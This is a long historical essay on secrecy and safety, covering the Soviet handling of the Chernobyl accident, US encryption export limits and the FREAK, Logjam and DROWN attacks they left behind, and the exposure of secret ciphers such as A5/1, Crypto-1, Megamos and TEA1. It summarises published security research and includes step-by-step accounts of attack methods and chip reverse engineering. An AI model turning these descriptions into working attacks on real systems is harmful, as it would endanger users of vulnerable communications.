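Experience with military reactors may also have made the designers complacent. A. K. Kalugin of the Kurchatov Institute wrote in 1990 that years of running military reactors without accidents had taught them to trust in correct instructions. But reactor accidents had killed sailors on several Soviet submarines. Kalugin may have been counting only reactors on land, but if the designers thought the military record was clean, secrecy had misled them as well as the public.

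Fifteen RBMK reactors were running by April 1986, and the ministries kept building more while work on new control rods was delayed. Less than six weeks after the explosion, the authorities announced that every RBMK would keep its main control rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core, which engineers could do by adjusting the switches that stopped the rods at the top.

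## The Soviet account of Chernobyl and the comparison with the bomb, 1986 to 1992

Ten weeks after the explosion, the Soviet leadership learned that the reactor's control rods could raise its power. The Soviet delegation did not disclose this to the foreign experts who met in Vienna that August to hear what had caused the accident.

### What the Politburo heard

On 3 July 1986 Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister who had led the government's inquiry, reported to the Politburo, the small committee that ran the Soviet Union. In the top-secret notes of the Politburo (1986), he names both of the reactor's main flaws. The void coefficient was twice what the designers had projected, and the control rods could speed up the chain reaction as they began to enter the core. Experts had told him that an international inspection would "ostracize" the reactor. But he said the causes "are not equivalent"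 and put the staff's mistakes first.

The ministries then blamed each other. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made nuclear weapons, was responsible for the design of the RBMK reactor. Its first deputy minister, Meshkov, insisted that the reactor was safe if operators followed the rules. When Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, asked who was responsible for 104 failures at Chernobyl in five years, Meshkov replied, "This is not our station". Valery Legasov, a senior scientist at the Kurchatov Institute, said that people had known about the reactor's weak spot for 15 years.

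Viktor Brukhanov, who had run the plant, said he had not known about the Leningrad accident of 1975 or why the rules required at least 15 rods in the core. He had been confident that the emergency button would work. Yet he was one of the plant heads who received the designers' 1984 letter about the rods, so either he had forgotten it or its reassurances had convinced him.

The public heard a simpler story. A newspaper report of 21 July on the Politburo's statement ran under the headline *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident*. It also mentioned a Soviet expert who had said the previous week that the country would keep building such reactors. But Shcherbina had asked the Politburo to start no new RBMK stations and to finish only the six units under construction.

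### The Vienna meeting

The IAEA held its review meeting from 25 to 29 August 1986, with more than 500 experts from 62 countries. Legasov led the Soviet delegation and spoke for five hours. Nuclear News (1986), an American trade magazine, called his talk unusually informative and self-critical by Soviet standards. He admitted that steam raised the reactor's power, and that the designers had made "a tremendous psychological mistake" by not stopping operators from overriding the safety systems.

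He also listed six violations by the staff and said the accident would not have happened if they had avoided any one of the first five. The IAEA's advisers reconsidered all six in 1992, after Soviet investigators compared them with the actual rules.

| Violation listed in Vienna | What the advisers concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Too few control rods left in the core | A real violation, but the staff probably did not know the figure and did not know why it mattered so much |
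| Power below the level in the test plan | A departure from the plan, though no rule forbade running at that level |
| All eight main pumps running, some too fast | No rule forbade using all eight, but the excess flow broke the rules |
| Automatic shutdown on loss of both turbines switched off | The rules required this at low power, and a shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
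| Shutdown on low water level or steam pressure switched off | Protection against low water still worked at a lower setting |
| Emergency cooling switched off | The chief engineer had approved it and it did not affect the accident, but leaving it off for 11 hours was careless |

Legasov's delegation did not mention that the rods could add reactivity. It described a new rule that kept rods 1.2 metres inside the core, which Nuclear News understood as a way to make them take effect sooner. The rule also dealt with the hidden flaw, because a rod that far in has already pushed nearly all the water out from below it.

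Shteynberg's commission found that reports to the government had identified some of the design faults by early June 1986, but the delegation left them out of its papers. Soon after the meeting, the Kurchatov Institute approved a report concluding that only the rod explanation fitted the available data. At least some of the people who prepared the Soviet account therefore probably left the faults out deliberately.

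### The first verdict

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advised the IAEA, had one week to write its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The report praised the "frank and open" Soviet presentation and concluded that the operators' errors and violations were the major factors in the accident. According to its timeline, the turbine shutdown signal that the staff had blocked "would have saved the reactor".

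The advisers warned that they had probably got some details wrong. They were independent of the Soviet government but depended on its delegation for nearly everything they knew about the accident. They had not seen the operating rules that the staff were accused of breaking. Their report repeated the Soviet experts' claim that the rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts of heat, but no such rule existed. NASA's reviewers had been in a similar position before the *Challenger* launch.

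### How foreign analysts found the rod effect

The delegation had, however, given out enough data for others to find what it left out. It had described where the rods were just before the accident and how power was concentrated near the top and bottom of the core. The fuel there was less used than the fuel in the middle, so steam would add less reactivity. With this smaller effect, some analysts' models could not reproduce a power surge as fast as the one the Soviet scientists had published. The analysts looked for another source of reactivity and found it in the graphite displacers below the rods.

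*Chernobyl – A Canadian Perspective*, by Snell and Howieson (1991), two engineers at Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, describes this work. Four of their colleagues and an American analyst calculated that steam alone would have been too weak to start a severe accident but would have accelerated a power surge that had already begun. Pressing the emergency button could have started such a surge. They presented their results in Zurich at a conference that opened on 30 August 1987. About a month later, at an IAEA conference in Vienna, a Soviet paper acknowledged the effect, but according to Shteynberg's commission it still upheld the official account of staff violations.

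The Canadian company had an interest in the answer, because steam also raises the power in the reactors it sells, though by much less. But assessments in the United States and Britain also found the explanation plausible. *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000* (Chan and Dastur, 1989) then showed that a scram would add about the same reactivity for a wide range of power distributions, as long as power was lower in the middle of the core than at the ends, so the fault did not depend on one unusual state of the core.

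The Vienna data therefore let outsiders work out in about a year what the designers had known since 1983 at the latest. This is good evidence that foreign engineers could have found the flaw before the accident if they had known enough about the rods and had a reason to study them. Even then, they would have needed a way to make a Soviet ministry act.

### The revised verdict and Dyatlov's objections

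The IAEA's advisers published their second report, INSAG-7, in November 1992. It put more weight than their first report, INSAG-1, on the reactor's design and on Soviet regulation. They wrote that their first account would have been different if the Soviet delegation had revealed the flaw in the control rods. But INSAG-7 "does not retract INSAG-1", and the advisers still thought that the operators had made serious misjudgements, above all by changing the test plan on the spot when the reactor was clearly not in the intended condition.

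Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, thought this was still unfair. He had received a radiation dose of about 600 rem in the accident and spent nearly four years in prison. In a 1995 article in Nuclear Engineering International, he argued that the emergency protection system had blown up the reactor. By his account, the staff pressed the button calmly because the work was finished. He had chosen 700 megawatts for the test himself, for reasons unrelated to the reactor's stability. He also complained that the advisers had accused people of breaking rules in documents the advisers had never seen.

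Dyatlov had a reason to defend himself, but INSAG-7 supports him on the power limit and the turbine signal. He was less convincing about the missing rods. He admitted that the margin had fallen to eight rods when the minimum was 15, but calculated that the difference added only about 0.14 per cent to a steam effect that was already 2.5 to 3 per cent. His calculation ignores the rod flaw, which a low margin also made worse.

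Dyatlov claimed that there had been warning signs before the accident. He wrote that operators had sometimes seen alarms for high or fast-rising power just after a scram and dismissed them as false. According to him, Ivanov, a Kurchatov Institute employee, had calculated the true effect of steam years before the accident, but his superiors did not believe him. Volkov, another employee, protested and was soon pensioned off as an invalid. If this is accurate, it fits Kantrowitz's account of how secret organisations treat dissent. Dyatlov also pointed out that the experts who had recently advised the IAEA included Cherkashov, who had signed the 1984 letter.

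### The bomb and the reactor

The Soviet Union seems to offer an almost ideal test of the asymmetry claim. The secret organisation that built the first Soviet bomb became the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for the RBMK reactor. The bomb was tested successfully in 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and an RBMK exploded at Chernobyl in 1986.

But this comparison is between the bomb's success as a product and the reactor's safety. The RBMK also did well as a product. Legasov told the Politburo that scientists from many countries had met in Finland that March and ranked the Leningrad plant third in the world for performance, and Chernobyl's Unit 4 was the best performer of its type. The plants that made the bomb had a terrible safety record, and workers and villagers around Mayak were harmed. The organisation got its bombs and its electricity but did badly on safety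 in both cases. The asymmetry claim predicts this pattern, but several things besides secrecy could have produced it.

The most important difference between the bomb and the reactor is probably that a bomb test shows immediately whether the design works. RBMKs had run for more than 100 reactor-years by 1986, and nearly all of that experience suggested that the design was sound. Secrecy did not create this difference, and Three Mile Island showed that a rare reactor state can surprise an open industry too. But there are usually warning signs first, and they have to reach someone who can put them together. RBMKs had 381 emergency shutdowns between 1981 and 1985, and Shcherbina admitted that nobody had drawn general conclusions from the accidents at nuclear plants. Secrecy made this harder, most clearly by hiding the cause of the Leningrad accident. The bomb-makers had less need to collect scattered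 warning signs.

The bomb-makers could also check their calculations against stolen American results. Soviet engineers developed the RBMK by themselves, and foreigners had only incomplete descriptions of it, partly because of Soviet secrecy. If the ministry had thought the reactor important enough, it could still have set up a second Soviet team to verify the work, as the hydrogen bomb project had.

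The historian Sonja Schmid puts more weight on organisation in *Producing Power* (2015), her history of the Soviet nuclear industry. She describes two professional cultures, the *atomshchiki*, who were physicists and designers from the weapons complex, and the *energetiki*, who planned and ran power stations of every kind. Nuclear plants did not fit neatly into either. Operators had great responsibility, but the designers did not trust them with everything about the reactor, because some of it counted as a military secret. Secrecy therefore helped to create the problem by limiting what each group could know. It doesn't explain everything, because Babcock & Wilcox failed to pass a warning between two of its own departments with no secrecy at all.

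Schmid does not blame the accident on the operators, the designers or the Soviet system alone. She considers the RBMK a reasonable choice at the time, since Soviet factories could build most of it and it could make plutonium if necessary. Her analysis is useful in correcting accounts that portray everyone involved as foolish or malicious, but it makes it harder to say which change would have prevented the accident.

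The lack of an independent regulator had more to do with secrecy. Gorbachev complained that the Ministry of Medium Machine Building had escaped scientific, state and party control, and its habit of judging its own work came from the weapons programme. The regulator had been part of that ministry until 1984. According to Shteynberg's commission, the official safety report for Units 3 and 4 listed none of the ways the design broke Soviet safety rules, and three supervisory bodies approved it. Because there were officially no violations, nobody worked out how to compensate for them. The bomb project had no independent regulator either, but a failed test would have revealed a faulty bomb without one.

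Finally, Brukhanov and his staff were under pressure to produce. He received double pay for meeting his electricity quota, and their pay also depended on output. Secrecy did not create these incentives, which many open industries share. The bomb-makers met their target by making a weapon that worked, but at a reactor, as at Mayak, safety could get in the way of the target.

Openness alone did not overcome this pressure. In 1979 Nikolai Dollezhal, the RBMK's chief designer, argued in *Kommunist*, the Communist Party's journal, against putting so many reactors near cities. The two ministries decided his warnings were unfounded. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986) records Gorbachev recalling that Dollezhal had then been "gagged". In April 1986 Chernobyl, about 100 kilometres from Kiev, had four reactors running and two more under construction.

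## Export controls on encryption and the weak keys they left behind, 1990 to 2016

Chernobyl's operators lacked information that the reactor's designers had. In the 1990s, by contrast, anyone could learn from a textbook how to encrypt a message well, but US law stopped American companies from freely selling strong encryption software to foreigners.

### Encryption on the Munitions List

The US Munitions List covered encryption software as well as missiles and tanks. To export it, a company needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the NSA. In 1992 the software industry negotiated faster approval for products whose ciphers had keys of no more than 40 bits. For RSA, which the software used to send those keys, the limit was 512 bits. The limits are not comparable, because an attacker breaks RSA by factoring a large number rather than by trying every key.

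The Clinton administration explained its export controls in November 1996, when it moved commercial encryption to a list run by the Commerce Department. In a memorandum, the White House (1996) argued that encryption in the hands of "international criminal organizations" could threaten Americans at home and abroad. It accepted that people increasingly needed encryption for legitimate privacy and that the market mattered to the American economy. In an executive order the same day, it said that exports could do harm even where foreigners could get similar products elsewhere. It added that the government could not discuss the evidence on foreign products in public or in court without revealing secrets. Outsiders therefore could not check one of the facts the policy most depended on.

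Companies shipped weak versions to keep their foreign customers. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, had invented the SSL protocol to protect web traffic, and SSL's successor, TLS, still does so. Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and everyone else one with 40-bit keys. Many Americans got the weak version too, because they had to show that they were in the United States to get the strong one.

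American web servers had to deal with both kinds of browser. To make this work, the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Attack of the week* (2015), the browser sends a list of the cipher suites (combinations of ciphers) it supports, and the server picks the best one they share. This kept weak encryption available in servers that also had strong encryption. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) points out that the 1999 TLS standard still included export-grade suites. The next version of the standard dropped them, but programmers left the code in their software and many website owners never switched it off.

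### Forty bits against 128

In the second version of SSL, an export-grade key had 128 bits, but the browser sent 88 of them unencrypted and protected only the other 40, according to *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016). An eavesdropper therefore had only 2⁴⁰ keys to try.

In July 1995 Hal Finney, an American programmer, recorded a fictitious encrypted order and challenged others to read it. Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, found the key in eight days using about 120 workstations and two parallel computers. He tested roughly 850,000 keys a second and searched a little over half of the possible keys. A second group found the same key at about the same time. Netscape replied that the attack had used about $10,000 worth of computing to read one message. That was a fair defense for credit card numbers, but business secrets could be worth more than $10,000.

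By 2016 Aviram and colleagues could test 515 million keys a second on a single graphics card that cost $400. At that speed the whole search takes

2⁴⁰ ÷ 515,000,000 ≈ 2,135 seconds, or about 36 minutes.

With all 128 bits secret, the search would take 2⁸⁸ times as long. Even a billion of these cards would need about 20 trillion years, more than a thousand times the age of the universe. The export limit saved users almost no time or money on encryption.

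### PGP and Bernstein

The rules also applied to people who gave software away. In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. From 1993 federal investigators looked into whether he had exported munitions without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

The investigation did little to contain PGP. Volunteers in Europe and New Zealand had released its second version from outside the United States in 1992. The export rules did not cover printed books, so in 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a later version from more than 6,000 printed pages.

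Open criticism made PGP safer. Zimmermann designed the cipher in the first version himself. At a conference in 1991, Eli Biham, who had recently published differential cryptanalysis with Shamir, told him about serious weaknesses in it. Zimmermann replaced it with a published Swiss cipher that used 128-bit keys.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked for permission first. In June 1992 he sent the State Department the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle and papers explaining it, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Snuffle was a short piece of code that turned a hash function, which the rules did not restrict, into a cipher, which they treated as a munition. Officials told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued.

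A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999. Judge Fletcher, writing for the majority, found that the export rules worked as a licensing scheme for publication, which the First Amendment rarely allows. The majority treated source code as speech but stressed that not all software is expression, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999).

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government loosened the rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but the case ended in 2003 without overturning them. The case probably helped persuade the government to loosen the rules, but it left no binding precedent.

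The government had been retreating in stages. Under an interim rule in the Federal Register (1996), companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let police obtain users' keys. The idea was close to the Clipper chip, and civil liberties groups disliked it for the same reasons. *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996), a bulletin from the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that international communications would stay vulnerable, because the dominant manufacturers were American and had to obey the export rules. In 1998 the government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export most products with keys of any length after a single review, and let people post source code online if they notified officials.

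### FREAK

By 2015 the main web browsers no longer asked for export-grade encryption, but many still accepted it, which made the FREAK attack possible.

Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, describe how they found the flaw. They sent TLS software messages in orders that the standard forbids and looked for programs that carried on regardless. Several accepted a 512-bit RSA key that they had never requested. An attacker who could alter traffic between a browser and a server, for example by controlling a Wi-Fi network, could exploit this in five steps:

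1. The browser asks the server for ordinary RSA encryption.
2. The attacker changes the request to export-grade RSA.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit key, which it signs with its long-term key.
4. The browser checks the signature, finds it genuine and uses the weak key.
5. The attacker, having factored the weak key, reads the secret that the browser sends and takes over the connection.

Factoring a 512-bit key takes hours, and a browser's connection would time out first. But making new RSA keys was slow, so many servers made one export-grade key when they started up and reused it until they restarted, often days later. An attacker could factor that key once and use it to attack every visitor until the restart. According to Green, the cryptographer Nadia Heninger factored several such keys on rented Amazon computers, each in about 7.5 hours and for $104.

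The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website. Green admits that this was not really an attack on the agency, because an outside company, Akamai, hosted the site.

### Logjam

Two months later a team that included some of the same people announced Logjam, an attack on the Diffie–Hellman method, which Williamson had found earlier at GCHQ. In this method the two sides openly agree on a prime number (23 in the earlier example), which the export rules limited to 512 bits.

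The FREAK attack needed a bug in the browser, but *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) traced the Logjam attack to the design of TLS. The server signs the prime it sends, but the signature does not cover its choice of cipher suite. An attacker can therefore ask the server for export-grade encryption and pass the signed 512-bit prime to the browser, which accepts it as an ordinary but small prime.

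The best known method of breaking Diffie–Hellman has a long first stage that depends only on the prime. Adrian and colleagues spent a week on this stage for each of two primes. For one prime, this included 15 hours collecting data on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores, then 120 hours solving a system of about 2.2 million equations. After that, they could break a connection in a median of 70 seconds.

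Two primes were enough because hardly anyone chose their own. They accounted for 92 per cent of the popular sites that supported export-grade Diffie–Hellman, mostly because one of them was built into many versions of Apache, a common web server. Some browsers would have timed out within 70 seconds, but the researchers could keep Firefox connections open indefinitely by sending warnings that reset the browser's timer. Most people setting up servers did not know, as mathematicians did, that attackers could do most of the work in advance.

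### DROWN

DROWN, an attack that Aviram and colleagues announced in March 2016, could decrypt recorded connections between modern browsers and servers, even though the browsers never used a weak key. It worked if any server with the same RSA key still supported SSL version 2, which Netscape had replaced twenty years earlier.

A browser that uses RSA puts its secret into a fixed format before encrypting it. In 1998 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that attackers could decrypt a recorded message if the server revealed whether messages had the right format. They could send the server many altered copies of the message and work out the original from its responses. Programmers responded by making servers continue with a random key when the format was wrong, so that both cases looked the same.

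In the old version of SSL, the server replies at once with something encrypted under the key it has just received. If the key has only 40 secret bits, an attacker can find it by trying every possible value. The attacker then sends the same message a second time. A correctly formatted message produces the same key both times, but a badly formatted one produces a new random key, so the attacker can again tell the two cases apart. Each correctly formatted message narrows down the browser's original secret.

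To decrypt one connection, Aviram and colleagues had to record about 1,000 connections, make about 40,000 more to the server and try about 2⁵⁰ (a million billion) keys. This took less than eight hours and cost $440 on Amazon's computers. They also found a faster version that took under a minute on one processor, using a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used free library for TLS. In the old protocol, only export-grade ciphers were supposed to send part of the key unencrypted, but OpenSSL servers accepted unencrypted key material with strong ciphers too. The bug dated from 1998 or earlier.

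### How many sites were exposed

Researchers scanned the internet for servers vulnerable to each attack. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) published the counts for FREAK, and the papers on Logjam and DROWN include their own counts. HTTPS is the encrypted version of the web's protocol, and a trusted certificate is one that browsers accept as proof of a site's identity.

| Attack | HTTPS sites among the million most popular | HTTPS servers with trusted certificates | All HTTPS servers |
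|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | 9.6% | 36.7% | 26.3% |
| Logjam, 2015 | 8.4% | 3.4% | No figure given |
| DROWN, early 2016 | 25% | 22% | 33% |

These figures count the servers an attacker could have used. FREAK also needed a vulnerable browser, but this was not much of a limit because Safari, Internet Explorer and Chrome on Android phones were all vulnerable. The DROWN figures are high partly because owners reused keys. Only 17 per cent of HTTPS servers supported the old protocol, but many others shared a key with a server that did, such as one handling email. Another OpenSSL bug let outsiders choose export-grade ciphers even where the owner had switched them off.

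Publication got many servers repaired quickly. Within about a week of the FREAK announcement, the share of servers with trusted certificates that were vulnerable fell from 36.7 to 6.5 per cent. Most of the repaired servers seem to have belonged to a few large hosting companies, which could fix thousands of sites at once. Among the most popular sites, the vulnerable share fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 per cent. The researchers had told the software makers about the flaw before they told the public.

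The earlier record is less favorable to openness. Anyone could read OpenSSL's code, yet the bug behind the faster DROWN attack stayed in it for about 17 years, until programmers unknowingly removed it in 2015 while fixing something else. In 1996, Schneier and a colleague published attacks on the second version of SSL and expected them to stop mattering once servers dropped it. Two decades later, about six million HTTPS servers still supported it.

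### Who paid, and what the government gained

The export rules limited the spread of strong protection more than they kept designs secret. The lengths of the weak keys were publicly known, so the keys were not hidden backdoors. Bernstein's case came closest to secrecy because he needed permission to publish his code, though he could have published it in a book without it.

Export law, not secrecy, made the protection of customers lag behind as browsers spread and online shopping grew. Doligez proved in public that 40-bit keys were too short, and American companies already knew how to make longer ones, but the law did not let them export those freely for several more years. The lag still looks like what the asymmetry claim predicts.

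Determined intelligence targets could avoid the weak keys fairly easily. According to Green, foreigners could bypass the checks on downloading strong browsers, or use encryption libraries written outside the United States. American companies also worked around the controls. RSA Security, for example, hired foreign developers because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it. The people left with 40-bit keys were mostly those who used whatever software came with their computer.

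Some of those people would have interested the NSA, though, because foreign officials and businesses also used standard software. In 1996 the American company Lotus began selling foreigners a version of its Notes office software with 64-bit keys. The software encrypted 24 bits of each key so that only the NSA could recover them. The agency then had 2⁴⁰ keys to try, and everyone else had about 17 million times as many. Users included members of the Swedish parliament and Swedish tax officials. The 64-bit keys protected them from criminals much better than 40-bit keys would have, while giving the NSA the same access.

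According to the National Academies committee that reviewed the policy in 1996, officials wanted the rules to delay the spread of strong encryption and did not expect to stop it. They also wanted to learn how products worked, which companies had to show the government when they applied for licences. The policy probably achieved both aims for most of the 1990s, and the intelligence may have been valuable. No public record shows how many messages the NSA read because of the rules, so nobody outside the government can weigh the gain against the harm.

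The harm outlasted the policy. The limits were meant to let the NSA read messages while keeping them safe from most other people, but that could work for only a few years. INRIA's researchers could break a 40-bit key in 1995, and by 2015 a 512-bit key cost about $100 to break. Servers vulnerable to FREAK included those for the White House, the tax authority and the FBI's page for reporting tips. No thefts using any of the three attacks are publicly known, so the damage may have been mostly the cost of finding and repairing the flaws.

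The NSA may not have needed export-grade keys by then. Leaked documents describe how it decrypted traffic on virtual private networks, which companies use to link their offices securely. Adrian and colleagues think the method is consistent with the agency having completed the long first stage for a common 1,024-bit prime. They estimate that this stage would take a year on about $13 million of special hardware. The evidence is circumstantial, but if they are right, the NSA was reading traffic protected by encryption that export rules had never weakened.

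## Secret ciphers in phones, cards and radios, 1994 to 2026

Anyone could look up how short an export-grade web key was, but buyers of mobile phones, entry cards and police radios in the same years usually could not find out how strong their encryption was, because manufacturers and standards bodies kept the ciphers secret. Leaks and reverse engineering (working out a design from the finished product) eventually exposed the seven ciphers below.

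| Cipher | In use from | Design exposed | Key length | What breaking it took | Scale of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1, phone calls | Early 1990s | Outline 1994, in full 1999 | 64 bits | Seconds to minutes on one PC, after long preparation | About 130 million customers |
| A5/2, phone calls | Early 1990s | 1999 | 64 bits | Under a second | About 100 million customers |
| Crypto-1, MIFARE Classic cards | About 1994 | 2007–2008 | 48 bits | Under a second | About 200 million cards in 2008 |
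| KeeLoq, car and garage remotes | Mid-1990s | 2006 | 64 bits | Two intercepted signals, once an attacker had the maker's master key | Several car makes |
| Megamos, car keys | Late 1990s | 2012, published 2015 | 96 bits | Two days at most, half an hour for many keys | Over 100 million chips, including other types |
| GEA-1, mobile data | About 2000 | 2021 | 64 bits | About 2⁴⁰ trials | Phones worldwide in the early 2000s |
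| TEA1, TETRA radio | Late 1990s | 2023 | 80 bits | 2³² trials, under a minute | TETRA as a whole: over 100 countries |

### Phones

All of these except KeeLoq are stream ciphers, which turn a key into a long run of bits, the keystream, and combine it with the message using ⊕. Anyone who can guess part of a message can therefore work out that part of the keystream, and attacks usually start there.

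A5/1 protected calls on GSM, the European mobile phone system. Export rules restricted it, so its designers made a weaker version, A5/2, for other markets. Marc Briceno recovered both designs from a phone in 1999, and other researchers broke A5/2 almost immediately. Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner (2001) then showed that a single PC could find an A5/1 key in real time.

A phone used the same key with A5/1 and A5/2. In 2003 Israeli researchers pointed out that an attacker posing as a base station could switch a phone to A5/2, find the key and then read calls that A5/1 had protected. The later FREAK and Logjam attacks forced browsers onto weak encryption in a similar way. The industry published the design of the next cipher, A5/3, in 2002.

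GEA-1 encrypted mobile internet traffic. It uses a 64-bit key to fill three shift registers, rows of bits that move along one place at each step. In *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021), Stennes, Rotella and colleagues found that two of the registers, which together hold 64 bits, could start in only 2⁴⁰ different states. An attacker with 65 known bits of keystream could search those states and deal with the third register separately. The researchers thought this weakness was very unlikely to have arisen by chance, and ETSI, the European standards body responsible, acknowledged that export rules had limited the cipher's strength.

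Their attack on the successor, GEA-2, was much less practical because it needed 1,600 bytes of known keystream. They saw no sign that GEA-2 had been deliberately weakened. Ruhr University Bochum (2021), where several of the researchers worked, reported that ETSI had decided phones should stop supporting GEA-2 as well.

### Reading Crypto-1 off the chip

MIFARE Classic is a contactless card made by NXP, formerly part of Philips. It opened office doors and paid for journeys on London's Oyster card. Its maker had sold over a billion and kept the Crypto-1 cipher secret for 14 years. The cipher existed only as circuitry, so there was no software to copy. Nohl, Evans and colleagues, in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, recovered it as follows:

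1. They dissolved the plastic card in acetone, which took about half an hour and left a chip of roughly one square millimetre.
2. They polished away its six layers one at a time with very fine sandpaper or polishing emulsion, and photographed each through an ordinary microscope at 500 times magnification.
3. They joined the photographs with free software for making panoramas.
4. The chip had several thousand logic gates of only about 70 types. After they had marked an example of each type, a program found the rest in under ten minutes.
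5. They looked for a row of 48 storage cells, one for each bit of the key, found it in a corner, and traced the wires around it by hand.
6. They worked out how the card fed its key and identity number into the cipher by changing both and seeing which combinations a reader still accepted.

The circuit was a single 48-bit shift register. At each step, 18 of its bits determined the new bit, and a filter turned 20 of the register's bits into one bit of keystream. An array of 64 programmable chips could try every key in under 50 minutes.

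The design was weaker than one would expect from its key length. The card's "random" numbers could take only 65,535 values and depended only on how long the card had been switched on, so an attacker who controlled the timing got the same number every time. Nohl and colleagues calculated that a 64-bit cipher with better random numbers would have fitted in the same area of chip. Cost explains some of the weakness, since cards with stronger, published ciphers cost at least twice as much. But an outside reviewer could have suggested the longer key and better random numbers before the first card went on sale, and these changes would have cost almost nothing.

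Nohl and Henryk Plötz presented part of this work in December 2007. Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, instead studied the radio signals between cards and readers, using a home-made device that cost about €40. The device, described in *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008), imitated a card and then stopped answering. Most readers responded with an encrypted "halt" command. The researchers knew the unencrypted command from a public standard, so they could recover 32 bits of keystream. They got another 32 bits from an earlier step of the exchange.

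The filter took its inputs only from odd-numbered places in the register. Because the register moved one place for each bit of keystream, alternate bits depended on separate halves of it. An attacker could work on two halves with about 17 million possible values each, instead of one register with 280 trillion. An ordinary computer recovered the key in less than a second, which let an attacker clone cards.

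A Radboud University group announced a flaw in the Mifare Classic card on 7 March 2008, according to the university's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008). NXP asked a Dutch court to block publication of the group's paper, and the judge refused on 18 July. Less than a year had passed between the first pictures of the circuit and a break that took under a second. Later attacks took a few minutes and needed only the card.

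### Car keys and the Megamos injunction

The specification of KeeLoq, the cipher in many remote controls for cars and garages, leaked in 2006. The most damaging attack measured how much electricity a chip used while encrypting, which revealed the manufacturer's master key. Strobel, Driessen and colleagues note in *Fuming Acid and Cryptanalysis* that a thief with that key could copy a remote by listening from several hundred metres away. Publishing the cipher earlier might not have prevented this, because the same kind of measurement can extract keys from good ciphers on badly protected chips.

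Megamos is a cipher in immobilisers, the devices that stop a car from starting without its own key. In *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer*, Verdult and Garcia (2015) found that the 96-bit secret key fed an internal state of only 56 bits, so 2⁵⁶ trials were enough, and a specialised computer could run them in two days. Many car keys also let anyone overwrite their secret 16 bits at a time, which allowed the researchers to find the whole secret in half an hour. Some manufacturers had set the first 32 bits to zero, which cut the time to minutes. The researchers got the cipher from a locksmiths' tool called Tango Programmer, so they did not need to take a chip apart.

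The researchers told the chip's maker about the flaw in November 2012. Volkswagen learned of the planned paper the following May and asked the High Court in London to block it. On 25 June 2013 the judge stopped publication. He accepted that academic free speech mattered but gave more weight to "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". Communications of the ACM (2013) reports that two critics, the lawyer Robert Carolina and the cryptographer Kenneth Paterson, thought the judge had misunderstood both secure design and responsible disclosure, the practice of giving a maker time to repair a flaw before publishing it.

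SOLV (2015) noted that the paper appeared in August 2015, almost two years after the conference it was written for. The two sides had agreed to remove one sentence. During the delay, other designers and car buyers could not read the evidence, while anyone with the locksmiths' software could still study the cipher. Police, who suspected electronic tools, had told the researchers that thieves were taking cars in ways nobody could explain. If they had known, some owners could have protected their keys by using a cheap radio device to lock the memory.

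The order had some benefit if it kept a ready-made method from car thieves while manufacturers corrected their settings, though there is no count of thefts to weigh that benefit against the harm. But the main flaw was in the cipher itself, which manufacturers could not repair in cars already on the road, so delay could only postpone the problem. The injunction may also have discouraged other researchers. According to *Above the Parapets*, a post by the campaign group disclose.io, a 2026 study by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas found that broad anti-hacking laws deter well-meant security research.

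### Police radio

Most police forces outside the United States use the TETRA radio system, as do railways, ports and power companies. ETSI standardised it in 1995 and published most of the standard, but showed the ciphers only to manufacturers and others who signed a confidentiality agreement.

Three researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue began trying to extract the secret TETRA ciphers in January 2021. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) explains how they took control of a Motorola radio through a software bug. The radio stored the ciphers encrypted with AES, the published American standard that replaced DES. The researchers fed random data to the protected part of the chip and timed its responses after clearing some of AES's lookup table from fast memory. Tiny delays revealed the AES key, which let them decrypt the ciphers.

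TEA1, the version for industry and some foreign police forces, accepted an 80-bit key but compressed it to 32 bits. A single graphics card tried every possibility in 52 seconds. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the responsible ETSI committee, defended the design in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He said that export rules had required it and that governments had strongly recommended secrecy. He also thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, which is hard to believe, because at the speed Doligez reached when he broke Netscape's 40-bit key in 1995, trying every 32-bit key would have taken about 84 minutes. Midnight Blue also ran its attack on a laptop from 1998.

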